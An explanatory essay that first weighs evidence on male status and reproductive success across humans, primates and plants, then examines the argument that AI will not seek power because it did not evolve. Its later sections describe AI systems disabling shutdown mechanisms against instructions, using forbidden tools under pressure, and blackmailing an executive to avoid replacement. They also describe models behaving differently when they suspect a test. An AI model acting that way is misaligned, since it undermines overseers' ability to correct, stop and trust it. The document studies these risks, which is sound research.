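Selection changes the next generation only if the trait is heritable. If genes passed from parents to offspring account for 30% of the variation in keenness, the average rises by about

0.3 × (0.18 + 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.03

standard deviations per generation. At that rate, keenness would rise by a full standard deviation in a little over 30 generations, which for humans is less than a thousand years. The time required is therefore short by evolutionary standards. Steadiness is a harder condition to meet, because keen males may also get injured or die young, and these costs could cancel the benefit.

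The division by two reflects the fact that every offspring has a mother as well as a father. Daughters also inherit their fathers' genes, so selection on males would make both sexes keener unless the genes had a stronger effect in males. An explanation of a specifically male drive has to assume this stronger effect.

### Men's status in 33 societies

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, a meta-analysis by von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), provides evidence that rank goes with reproduction in humans. It combines 288 statistical associations from 46 studies, limited to societies where contraception and modern medicine had little influence. The measures of status were physical formidability (such as height, strength or a record as a warrior), hunting skill, wealth and political influence. The measures of reproduction ranged from number of wives and affairs to number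 of surviving children.

The average association between men's status and their reproduction, measured as Fisher's *z*, was 0.19, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.31. Fisher's *z* is almost the same as a correlation when the value is small, so status accounts for less than 4% of the variation in men's reproduction. Status is therefore a weak predictor of how many children a man will have, but weak selection can still have large effects if it persists.

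The relationship depended on the measure of reproduction and on whether men could have several wives:

| Measure of reproduction | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.38) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.26) |
| Children born | 0.25 (0.18 to 0.32) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) |
| Mating success | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) |
| Survival of children | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) |
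| Qualities of the wife, such as youth | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.08) | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |

Status was more closely related to births and mating than to children's survival, so von Rueden and Jaeggi concluded that the traits that bring status evolved more for winning mates than for raising children.

However, number of mates probably explains only part of the benefit of status. If status increased a man's surviving children only by bringing him more mates, its correlation with children would equal its correlation with mates times the correlation between mates and children. That last correlation averaged 0.66 for males in Janicke's 48 animal species. Even with that high figure, the result for polygynous societies would be 0.20 × 0.66 = 0.13, less than half of the 0.30 observed. This comparison is rough because the rows draw on different studies, some of which measured mating success crudely, for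 example by age at marriage. Some of the remaining benefit may arise because high-status men stay married longer or are healthier.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that the link between men's status and reproduction did not differ significantly between foragers and other societies. The average correlation was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who tend gardens with simple tools, 0.18 for farmers and 0.29 for herders, though the herders' figure rests on only 15 results. Some anthropologists had expected status to matter little until farming and herding allowed a few men to accumulate wealth. The result for foragers is important because humans lived by hunting and gathering for more than 90% of their history as a species, mostly in monogamous or serially monogamous unions, according to *Polygyny without wealth*, a study of the BaYaka of Central Africa.

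These averages suggest the link could be very old, but the forager interval runs from 0.05 to 0.32, and living foragers may differ from ancestral ones. Foragers also differ among themselves. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* says the link between hunting reputation and reproduction is less clear in very egalitarian groups such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Batek of Malaysia. *Status does not predict stress*, an article on Hadza women, cites evidence that good Hadza hunters have higher reproductive success, but also reports that the Hadza actively discourage status-seeking by either sex. A man in such a society might gain from hunting well but lose from openly seeking status.

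### Which kind of status, and which came first

None of the four measures of status shows how much a man wanted status. A tall man may become a leader because others choose him, and a good hunter may simply like hunting. Von Rueden and Jaeggi consider political influence the closest of the four to status itself and treat the others as traits that tend to bring status.

People can also gain status without dominating anyone. Anthropologists distinguish dominance, which rests on the ability to harm others, from prestige, which rests on skill, knowledge or generosity. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among Tsimane men in the Bolivian Amazon, both those who could win fights and those with prestige had more children within marriage and more affairs. Only the prestigious men also lost fewer children and married women who started having children younger. Among the BaYaka,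 men who were more popular in gift-giving games were more likely to have several wives. If these patterns are old, selection may have favoured a wish for respect at least as much as a wish for control.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a large family may raise a man's status. Grown sons and the relatives of several wives can support him in disputes, and his children's work can add to his wealth. Age could also produce a false link, since older men have had more time to gain both status and children. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that whether the original studies had allowed for age made no difference to the average link.

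Reverse causation is least plausible for height, because having many wives cannot make a man taller. Physical formidability predicted reproduction about as well as the other measures did, which suggests that the link between status and reproduction is not entirely due to large families raising men's status. But good health in childhood could make a man both taller and more fertile. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure unmarried men's status, and preferably their desire for it, and then follow the men for decades.

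Heritability is the least tested step. Von Rueden and Jaeggi did not estimate it but suggested that men may share an inherited tendency to adjust their status-seeking to other traits, such as strength or intelligence. A drive that everyone shares would show little heritable variation today, even if it varied when it first evolved, so low heritability in living men would not refute the evolutionary explanation. Men's wish for rank could also be heritable without ever having brought them more mates, so high heritability would not confirm the explanation.

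### Rank and fatherhood in other primates

Rank is much more closely tied to mating in other primates than in humans. Von Rueden and Jaeggi analysed 53 published results on male rank and mating success in other primates and found an average of 0.80. In their abstract they call this a correlation, but it is a Fisher's *z* value, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.66. The fairest human comparison is the figure of 0.20 for mating success in polygynous societies.

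DNA tests show that top-ranking (alpha) male crested macaques can father most infants. In *Female fertile phase synchrony, and male mating and reproductive skew, in the crested macaque*, alpha males sired 12 of 14 infants. *Highly Polymorphic Microsatellite Markers for the Assessment of Male Reproductive Skew* covers 63 infants in three groups. Alpha males sired an average of 65% of infants per year, ranging from 29% to 100% depending on the group and year. Males of this species fight for the top position, so selection could plausibly favour a drive to compete.

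Japanese macaques are a counterexample, because males competed for mates but dominance over other males did not make females accept them. In *My studies of primates*, Takahata describes seeing high-ranking males interrupt subordinates' matings in the 1970s. The females often rejected the top males, and most interrupted pairs soon resumed mating. High-ranking males took part in only 15% of the matings that occurred when a female was likely to conceive. Takahata and colleagues later compared several groups over 12 mating seasons and found a significant correlation between rank and mating success in only one case.

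High rank can also give a male more offspring without increasing how often he mates. *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females* (Toda and Furuichi, 2026) reports on one group of wild bonobos observed for 153 days. High- and low-ranking males mated equally often, but high-ranking males had a disproportionate share of matings with females that were probably fertile. The paper cites genetic research in which the most successful male bonobos sired 69% of offspring on average, compared with 44% for the most successful male chimpanzees. Researchers would miss most of this advantage if they only counted matings, or if they counted every partner when applying the selection formula.

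The bonobos also show why high rank is poor evidence of a strong drive. Three of the four highest-ranking males in the group were sons of its highest-ranking female. Bonobo mothers help their sons reach fertile females and support them in fights, so a male may owe his position largely to his mother. *The rhesus macaque as a success story of the Anthropocene* reports that male newcomers enter a group at the bottom and rise mainly by staying longer. In that system, selection might favour patience and survival more than aggression.

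In white-faced capuchins, too, high rank brings males many offspring with little open conflict over mates. *Dominance rank, facial morphology and testes size in male white-faced capuchins* reports that alpha males sire about 80% to 100% of the young in their groups. Females often mate with subordinates in full view of the alpha, but earlier research suggests that they choose him when they can conceive.

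In primates, too, it is hard to tell whether high rank leads to more offspring or the reverse. High-ranking rhesus males in stable groups had sired many offspring in earlier years. *Age negatively impacts reproduction in high-ranking male rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago* notes that long tenure at the top may have given them more offspring, or that males with many offspring may have found it easier to rise. Assamese macaques provide better evidence because researchers followed the order of events. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* reports that macaque males with stronger bonds formed more coalitions, then rose in rank, and eventually sired more offspring. These males gained rank through alliances as well as aggression.

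### A steep slope without a motive

Sexual selection is easy to separate from motivation in plants. *Mercurialis annua* is a small, wind-pollinated herb with separate male and female plants. In *Do metrics of sexual selection conform to Bateman's principles in a wind-pollinated plant?* (2019), Tonnabel, David and Pannell grew 100 males and 100 females in each of two gardens, with pots a metre apart in one and 20 centimetres apart in the other. They counted each female's seeds and used DNA to identify the fathers of a sample of the seeds.

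All three of Bateman's principles held in both gardens. In the sparse garden, the opportunity for selection (*I*) was 0.53 for males and 0.28 for females, and the opportunity for sexual selection (*Is*) was 0.26 for males and 0.12 for females. Male plants with more mates had more offspring, but the slope relating offspring to mates was not positive for females in either garden. Tonnabel and colleagues tested whether this slope differed between the sexes and reported values of 1.52 for the sparse garden and 1.14 for the dense one.

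The value of 1.52 must be the gap between the male and female slopes. It cannot be the male slope alone, because a relative slope cannot exceed √(*I* ÷ *I*ₛ), which is 1.43 for these males. The gap exceeds 1.43 because the female slope was slightly negative.

The trait that brought males more mates was how far their pollen travelled. In the dense garden, a male whose pollen travelled one standard deviation further had more mates by 0.41 times the average. Taking 1.14 as roughly the male slope there, selection on pollen distance comes to about

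0.41 × 1.14 ≈ 0.47

standard deviations. This may be too high, because Tonnabel and colleagues estimated pollen distances partly from the DNA data they used to count mates. The amount of pollen a male produced had no detectable effect on his number of mates.

These male plants have a steep Bateman gradient, vary widely in number of mates and have a trait that appears to be under strong selection, but they have no nervous system and so no drive for dominance. Selection through number of mates favours any trait that brings more mates, which in this plant probably means longer flower stalks or branches. In animals, the same kind of selection could produce a motive to compete, but it could also produce keener senses, a louder call or faster sperm. Large variance among males, even with a steep Bateman gradient, is therefore not enough to produce a drive for dominance.

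In some plants, the difference in slope exists between the male and female functions of one individual. Barbot, Dufaÿ and colleagues (2026), in *Pollinator abundance shapes sexual selection in an angiosperm*, studied *Brassica rapa*, whose flowers produce both pollen and seeds. They tracked bumblebees moving among the plants and tested the parentage of the seeds. When bees were reasonably common, plants that exported pollen to more mates fathered more seeds, but plants that received pollen from more mates did not produce more seeds of their own. When they inferred mates from parentage alone, extra mates appeared to benefit both functions, an inflation that also occurs in junglefowl.

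### Rank that brings food and safety

Rank can also increase reproduction without bringing more mates. In the invented group, suppose rank gave females better food, so that keen females had 10% more young than average and the others 10% fewer, though both had the same number of mates. Selection for keenness in females would then be 0.10, more than three times the 0.03 that came from differences in number of mates.

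Many female mammals do benefit from high rank. *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (Shivani, Huchard and Lukas, 2022) combined 444 results from 86 species. High-ranking females generally reproduced more successfully, although the average benefit may be overestimated because studies that found no benefit were less likely to be published. Rank affected the number of offspring females produced more than it affected survival. The benefit was greatest in species where one dominant female breeds and others help her.

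Shivani and colleagues found that rank did not matter more where food was scarce, contrary to their expectation. Priority at food therefore does not fully explain why rank matters. In some species a dominant female gains by preventing other females from breeding, so females can also compete over reproduction itself without competing for more males.

Spotted hyenas are the clearest case of rank benefiting females. High rank gives them first access to food and the best dens, and more support from other hyenas. *The legacy of privilege* reports that high-ranking females start breeding earlier, breed more often, lose fewer cubs and live longer. Over their whole breeding careers, the number of offspring varied about as much among males as among females, with a multinomial index (*M*) of 0.78 for males and 0.76 for females. Selection can therefore favour seeking or defending rank even in a species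 where reproductive success does not vary more among males than among females.

The hyenas also show how the heritability step can go wrong, because families can keep a high rank for generations without having genes for greater ambition. Cubs take their rank from their mother through social support, and daughters keep it while most sons lose it by moving to another clan. Tracing ancestry back through mothers, *The legacy of privilege* found that the share of females born to a top-ranking mother rose by an average of 32% with each generation. When the researchers randomly reassigned mothers within clans, which removed the inheritance of rank, the share rose by only 15%.

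Women compete for status too, though researchers have studied this less. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* describes women's competition as "less overt but equally important". Rank may bring either sex allies, food in a shortage, and help during illness or conflict. People can also learn that rank brings these benefits, without inheriting a special desire for it. These explanations apply to both sexes, so they do not account for a stronger drive in men unless men gain more from rank or lose less in getting it.

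Greater variance among males is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a dominance drive, but it may contribute to one. This is most plausible in species such as crested macaques, where males fight for a position whose holder fathers most of the offspring. In men, a contribution is plausible but probably smaller, because status is only weakly related to number of mates and part of its benefit seems to come in other ways. Male variance could help explain why the drive is stronger in men than in women, but only if men who wanted rank more had more children as a result, which these studies did not measure.

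## The argument that AI will not seek power because it did not evolve

Some well-known sceptics about AI takeover argue that people evolved to want power over one another because their ancestors competed to survive and reproduce. Since AI systems have no such ancestors, the sceptics conclude that nobody should expect these systems to want control.

### Three versions

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the argument in a short essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He complained that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He also found it telling that few people imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

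His 2018 version, *We're told to fear robots* in Popular Science, does not mention sex differences. He calls natural selection "an inherently competitive process" and says this is why human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. He argues that a designed system could just as easily be selfless.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct, which they see as the source of the impulse to dominate. To support this, they point to male elephants, which fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate, and to female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They conclude that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

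| Version | Where the drive comes from | Role of males |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker, 2015 | Natural selection on testosterone-sensitive circuits | Central |
| Pinker, 2018 | Natural selection as a competitive process | None |
| Zador and LeCun, 2019 | Natural selection for survival | Supporting examples |

None of the three mentions Bateman, and only Zador and LeCun refer to males competing for mates.

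Pinker and LeCun both remain sceptical. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and accused him of promoting the claim that people fear AI only because they are male. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. The Decoder reports that LeCun thinks people wrongly equate intelligence with dominance, since the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares future AI systems to diligent research assistants and says that even if they are better scientists than people, "we will still be their boss".

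### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not supply the goals.
2. The human drive for dominance came from natural selection.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. AI systems therefore have no drive for dominance unless people give them one.
5. Without such a drive, an AI system has no reason to seek power.
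6. AI systems will therefore not seek power unless people give them the drive.

The first step is widely accepted, even by people who fear AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a very similar claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

The fourth step does not strictly follow from the second and third, because the cause of the drive in humans need not be its only possible cause. A house without wiring can still burn down, even if faulty wiring caused a fire in another house. The fifth step is a stronger claim, because it also excludes every other reason for seeking power.

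Bateman's evidence bears only on the second step, and only if "natural selection" there means competition among males for mates. Even if perfect evidence showed that males in every species had steeper Bateman gradients than females, it would support only one cause of one drive. It would not show that this cause had produced the drive, since large variance among males is neither necessary nor sufficient for a wish to dominate. It would also have no bearing on the fifth step.

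Weak evidence for Bateman's principle also does little damage to the argument. Even if Bateman had been wrong about every species he discussed, Pinker could still trace the human drive for power to competition for food, safety and allies, as he did in broad terms in 2018. Zador and LeCun could drop their elephant example and keep their main point about survival.

Pinker's remark about "female lines" depends more on sex differences, but Bateman's principles do not imply that females have no desire for rank. Although sexual selection is stronger in males on average, females of many social mammals also benefit from high rank. Female Asian elephants are only one example, and spotted hyenas, whose females usually outrank males, would support a different conclusion.

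### Selection and imitation in AI

The third step is true in the sense that matters most to Zador and LeCun, because no population of AI systems struggled for food and mates over millions of years. But developers do select among behaviours. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun describes how a language model produces many answers, people or automatic checks rate them, and the model's parameters are changed to favour answers that score well. This rewards high scores rather than survival, so it gives no general reason to expect a survival instinct. However, training can favour forbidden shortcuts if they raise the score.

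Future systems might also evolve more literally. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI able to evolve could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, according to an article in Quillette (2026). Copies that spread more successfully would then become more common, whatever their designers wanted. This warning concerns a possible kind of AI and is not evidence that today's systems have such a drive.

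Imitation is a more immediate problem for the fourth step. Language models learn by predicting human writing, which includes memoirs of politicians, advice on office rivalry and novels about revenge. A model can learn to reproduce ambitious behaviour from these without having evolved itself, though the motive would still have begun with human evolution.

### Power as a means

The main challenge to the fifth step is the instrumental argument that resources and control help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may seek them without wanting them for their own sake. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that systems pursuing goals will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources unless designers counteract these tendencies. By "drives" he meant steps that an agent able to plan would find useful, not inherited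 urges.

Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals would converge on similar means. His list of these means included self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, includes a scenario in which an AI system kills nearly everyone. Pinker (2026) quotes the scenario at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In the quoted passage, the system covers the land with factories and solar panels and then finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". Its motive is instrumental, which is easy to mistake for a drive for dominance. Showing that AI has no alpha-male psychology would therefore not make the scenario less likely.

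The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the point briefly in *Human Compatible* (2019): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In an online exchange with LeCun and Zador about their article, he described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and that can stop a person from switching it off. An invented calculation shows how the incentive arises. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time if it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that the person will switch it off first. Its chance of delivering the coffee is

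0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

If it disables the switch, the chance rises to 95%. More generally, disabling the switch pays if

chance of being switched off × chance of success if left on × value of the goal > cost of disabling the switch.

If the coffee is worth 1, the left side of the inequality is 0.095. The robot needs only a goal and the ability to compare plans, not a fear of death or a wish for control. But most replies to the instrumental argument concern how large the loss on the right side would be.

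### Building in limits

LeCun replied to Russell that a robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He also expected designers to add further terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he still expects future systems to pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make them safe by design, and that he compares the problem to aircraft safety.

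In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.2 would be enough to deter the robot from touching the switch, because it exceeds the gain of 0.095. But a fixed penalty fails if the goal is valuable enough. If success were worth 100 coffees, the gain would be 9.5. An absolute rule against touching the switch avoids that problem, but the robot might get the same result by locking the person out of the room. Designers would have to forbid any interference with human control and make the system recognise it in unfamiliar forms.

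LeCun criticises pure language models because they do not search for a sequence of actions that leads to a desired state. He wants to build systems that do, which makes this issue more pressing, because Russell's example applies most directly to such systems. But they may be easier to constrain, because their objective is explicit, whereas a language model's goals, if it has any, are hard to find in its parameters.

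Pinker has made similar replies. In 2015 he thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would not build in safeguards, and he expected plenty of time to test them because AI progress was slow. His claim about slow progress has held up poorly. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) points to successive GPT models that overcame the failures Pinker had cited, and to an internal OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

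In 2018 Pinker added that a truly intelligent system would not flood a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, because intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and understanding what people mean. This is a good objection to stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request, but it does not show that a machine which understands the request will want to fulfil it as intended. Pinker himself began from the premise that intelligence does not supply goals. If so, a machine could understand human wishes without having the goal of respecting them, just as a con artist may understand his victim very well and still cheat him.

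Russell agrees with LeCun that design can remove the incentive to resist. He and three colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, modelled one way to do it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

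0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

If it waits and lets the person stop a bad plan, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the expected value is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and a robot that thinks the person often makes mistakes may prefer to go ahead. Even so, the model shows that having a goal does not inevitably make a robot want to stay on. Russell and LeCun mostly disagree about how hard it will be to build powerful systems that reliably behave this way.

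### How far usefulness goes

An agent may not seek power even if power would be useful to it. More money would help most people with most of their plans, but few of them rob banks, because robbery is wrong, the risk of prison is high, and there are easier ways to get money. Likewise, an AI system that needs electricity may find it much easier to use the supply it has than to take over a power station. In the inequality, the cost term is then too large. This answer works best for systems that people can easily catch and stop, and it weakens as systems become more capable. The dispute between Pinker and Alexander about the limits of intelligence therefore also matters for motives.

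A more formal debate concerns agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one outcome and the right path leads to a junction with three others. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, it will go right with a probability of 3/4. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many environments, most goals make it best to keep more options open, and an agent has very few options once it is switched off.

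In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what ideally rational agents would do if their desires were random. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and prefer choices that allow more choices later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that the instrumental argument at best weakly supports the prediction that superintelligent AI would probably cause a catastrophe.

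Gallow's result narrows the argument but does not eliminate it. An agent that wants to preserve its desires and keep its options open has reason to resist correction or shutdown. But going right at a fork is very different from taking over a country, and developers don't choose goals at random. These proofs don't show whether real training makes power-seeking more or less likely than random goals would.

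Arepo (2026), a forum writer who disclaims expertise, goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the concept is too vague to have made meaningful predictions and belongs to a class of theories, formed before there was data, that have usually failed. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because "most goals" and "more power" mean little until someone specifies which goals, how much power and what an AI would give up to get it. That is a reason to state the prediction more exactly. The coffee example is already exact enough to test, so calling the concept incoherent overstates the case. Arepo also quotes Gallow's remark that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair", which is a good reason to look at how models behave.

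### What language models do in tests

Udari Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues tested a dozen models in *PropensityBench* (2025). Each model had a task, a permitted tool and a forbidden tool that would work better. The nearly 6,000 scenarios covered dangerous uses of computing, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts by a model to gain resources or spread without permission. The researchers then made the permitted tool fail and added pressure, such as a deadline. On average, models used the forbidden tool in about 47% of scenarios under pressure and about 19% without pressure.

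*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, 2026) describes another experiment, which gave 13 models simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. One did so in 97% of trials under some wordings of the prompt, even though the instructions explicitly told it not to. The rate of interference varied greatly between models and with small changes in wording.

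These results count against a simple form of the conclusion, because some systems that never evolved do use tools and control that people have denied them. But finishing a set of problems is a modest aim, and disabling a shutdown script for a few minutes is not a general pursuit of power. The rates also describe particular models in situations that researchers designed to elicit this behavior, and companies have since replaced many of those models.

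Incidents outside the laboratory can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) treats an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as an example of a mundane security danger, which he thinks AI companies make worse by worrying about a "machine god".

The cause of such behaviour is harder to establish than its frequency. At least three explanations fit the tests, including the rise from 19% to 47% under pressure. A model may work out that extra access would help it finish, as the instrumental argument predicts. It may have learned during training that finished tasks earn high scores, and so give the task more weight than the prohibition, without any plan. Or it may imitate people, who also cut corners when a deadline approaches.

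Zador and LeCun dismissed HAL and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, as science-fiction clichés, but language models are trained on text about both. A model given a scenario in which an AI faces shutdown may continue the story as such fiction usually does, with the AI resisting.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere placed models in an invented company where an executive planned to replace them, and let them find compromising emails about him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was a test. The researchers did not assign the model's stated belief, so something else could explain the difference. If the difference is real, tests that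 models recognise could understate how harmfully they behave elsewhere.

Researchers could separate the explanations better by varying whether the forbidden access helps with the task. A model that reasons instrumentally should take the access only when it helps, while one that copies ambitious people or acts out a story about rebellious machines might take it either way. Training otherwise similar models with and without such stories would test the influence of fiction directly. If a model trained on text with little ambition in it still took useful access, that would be much stronger evidence for the instrumental argument, and if it did not, that would suggest the motive had come from human writing.
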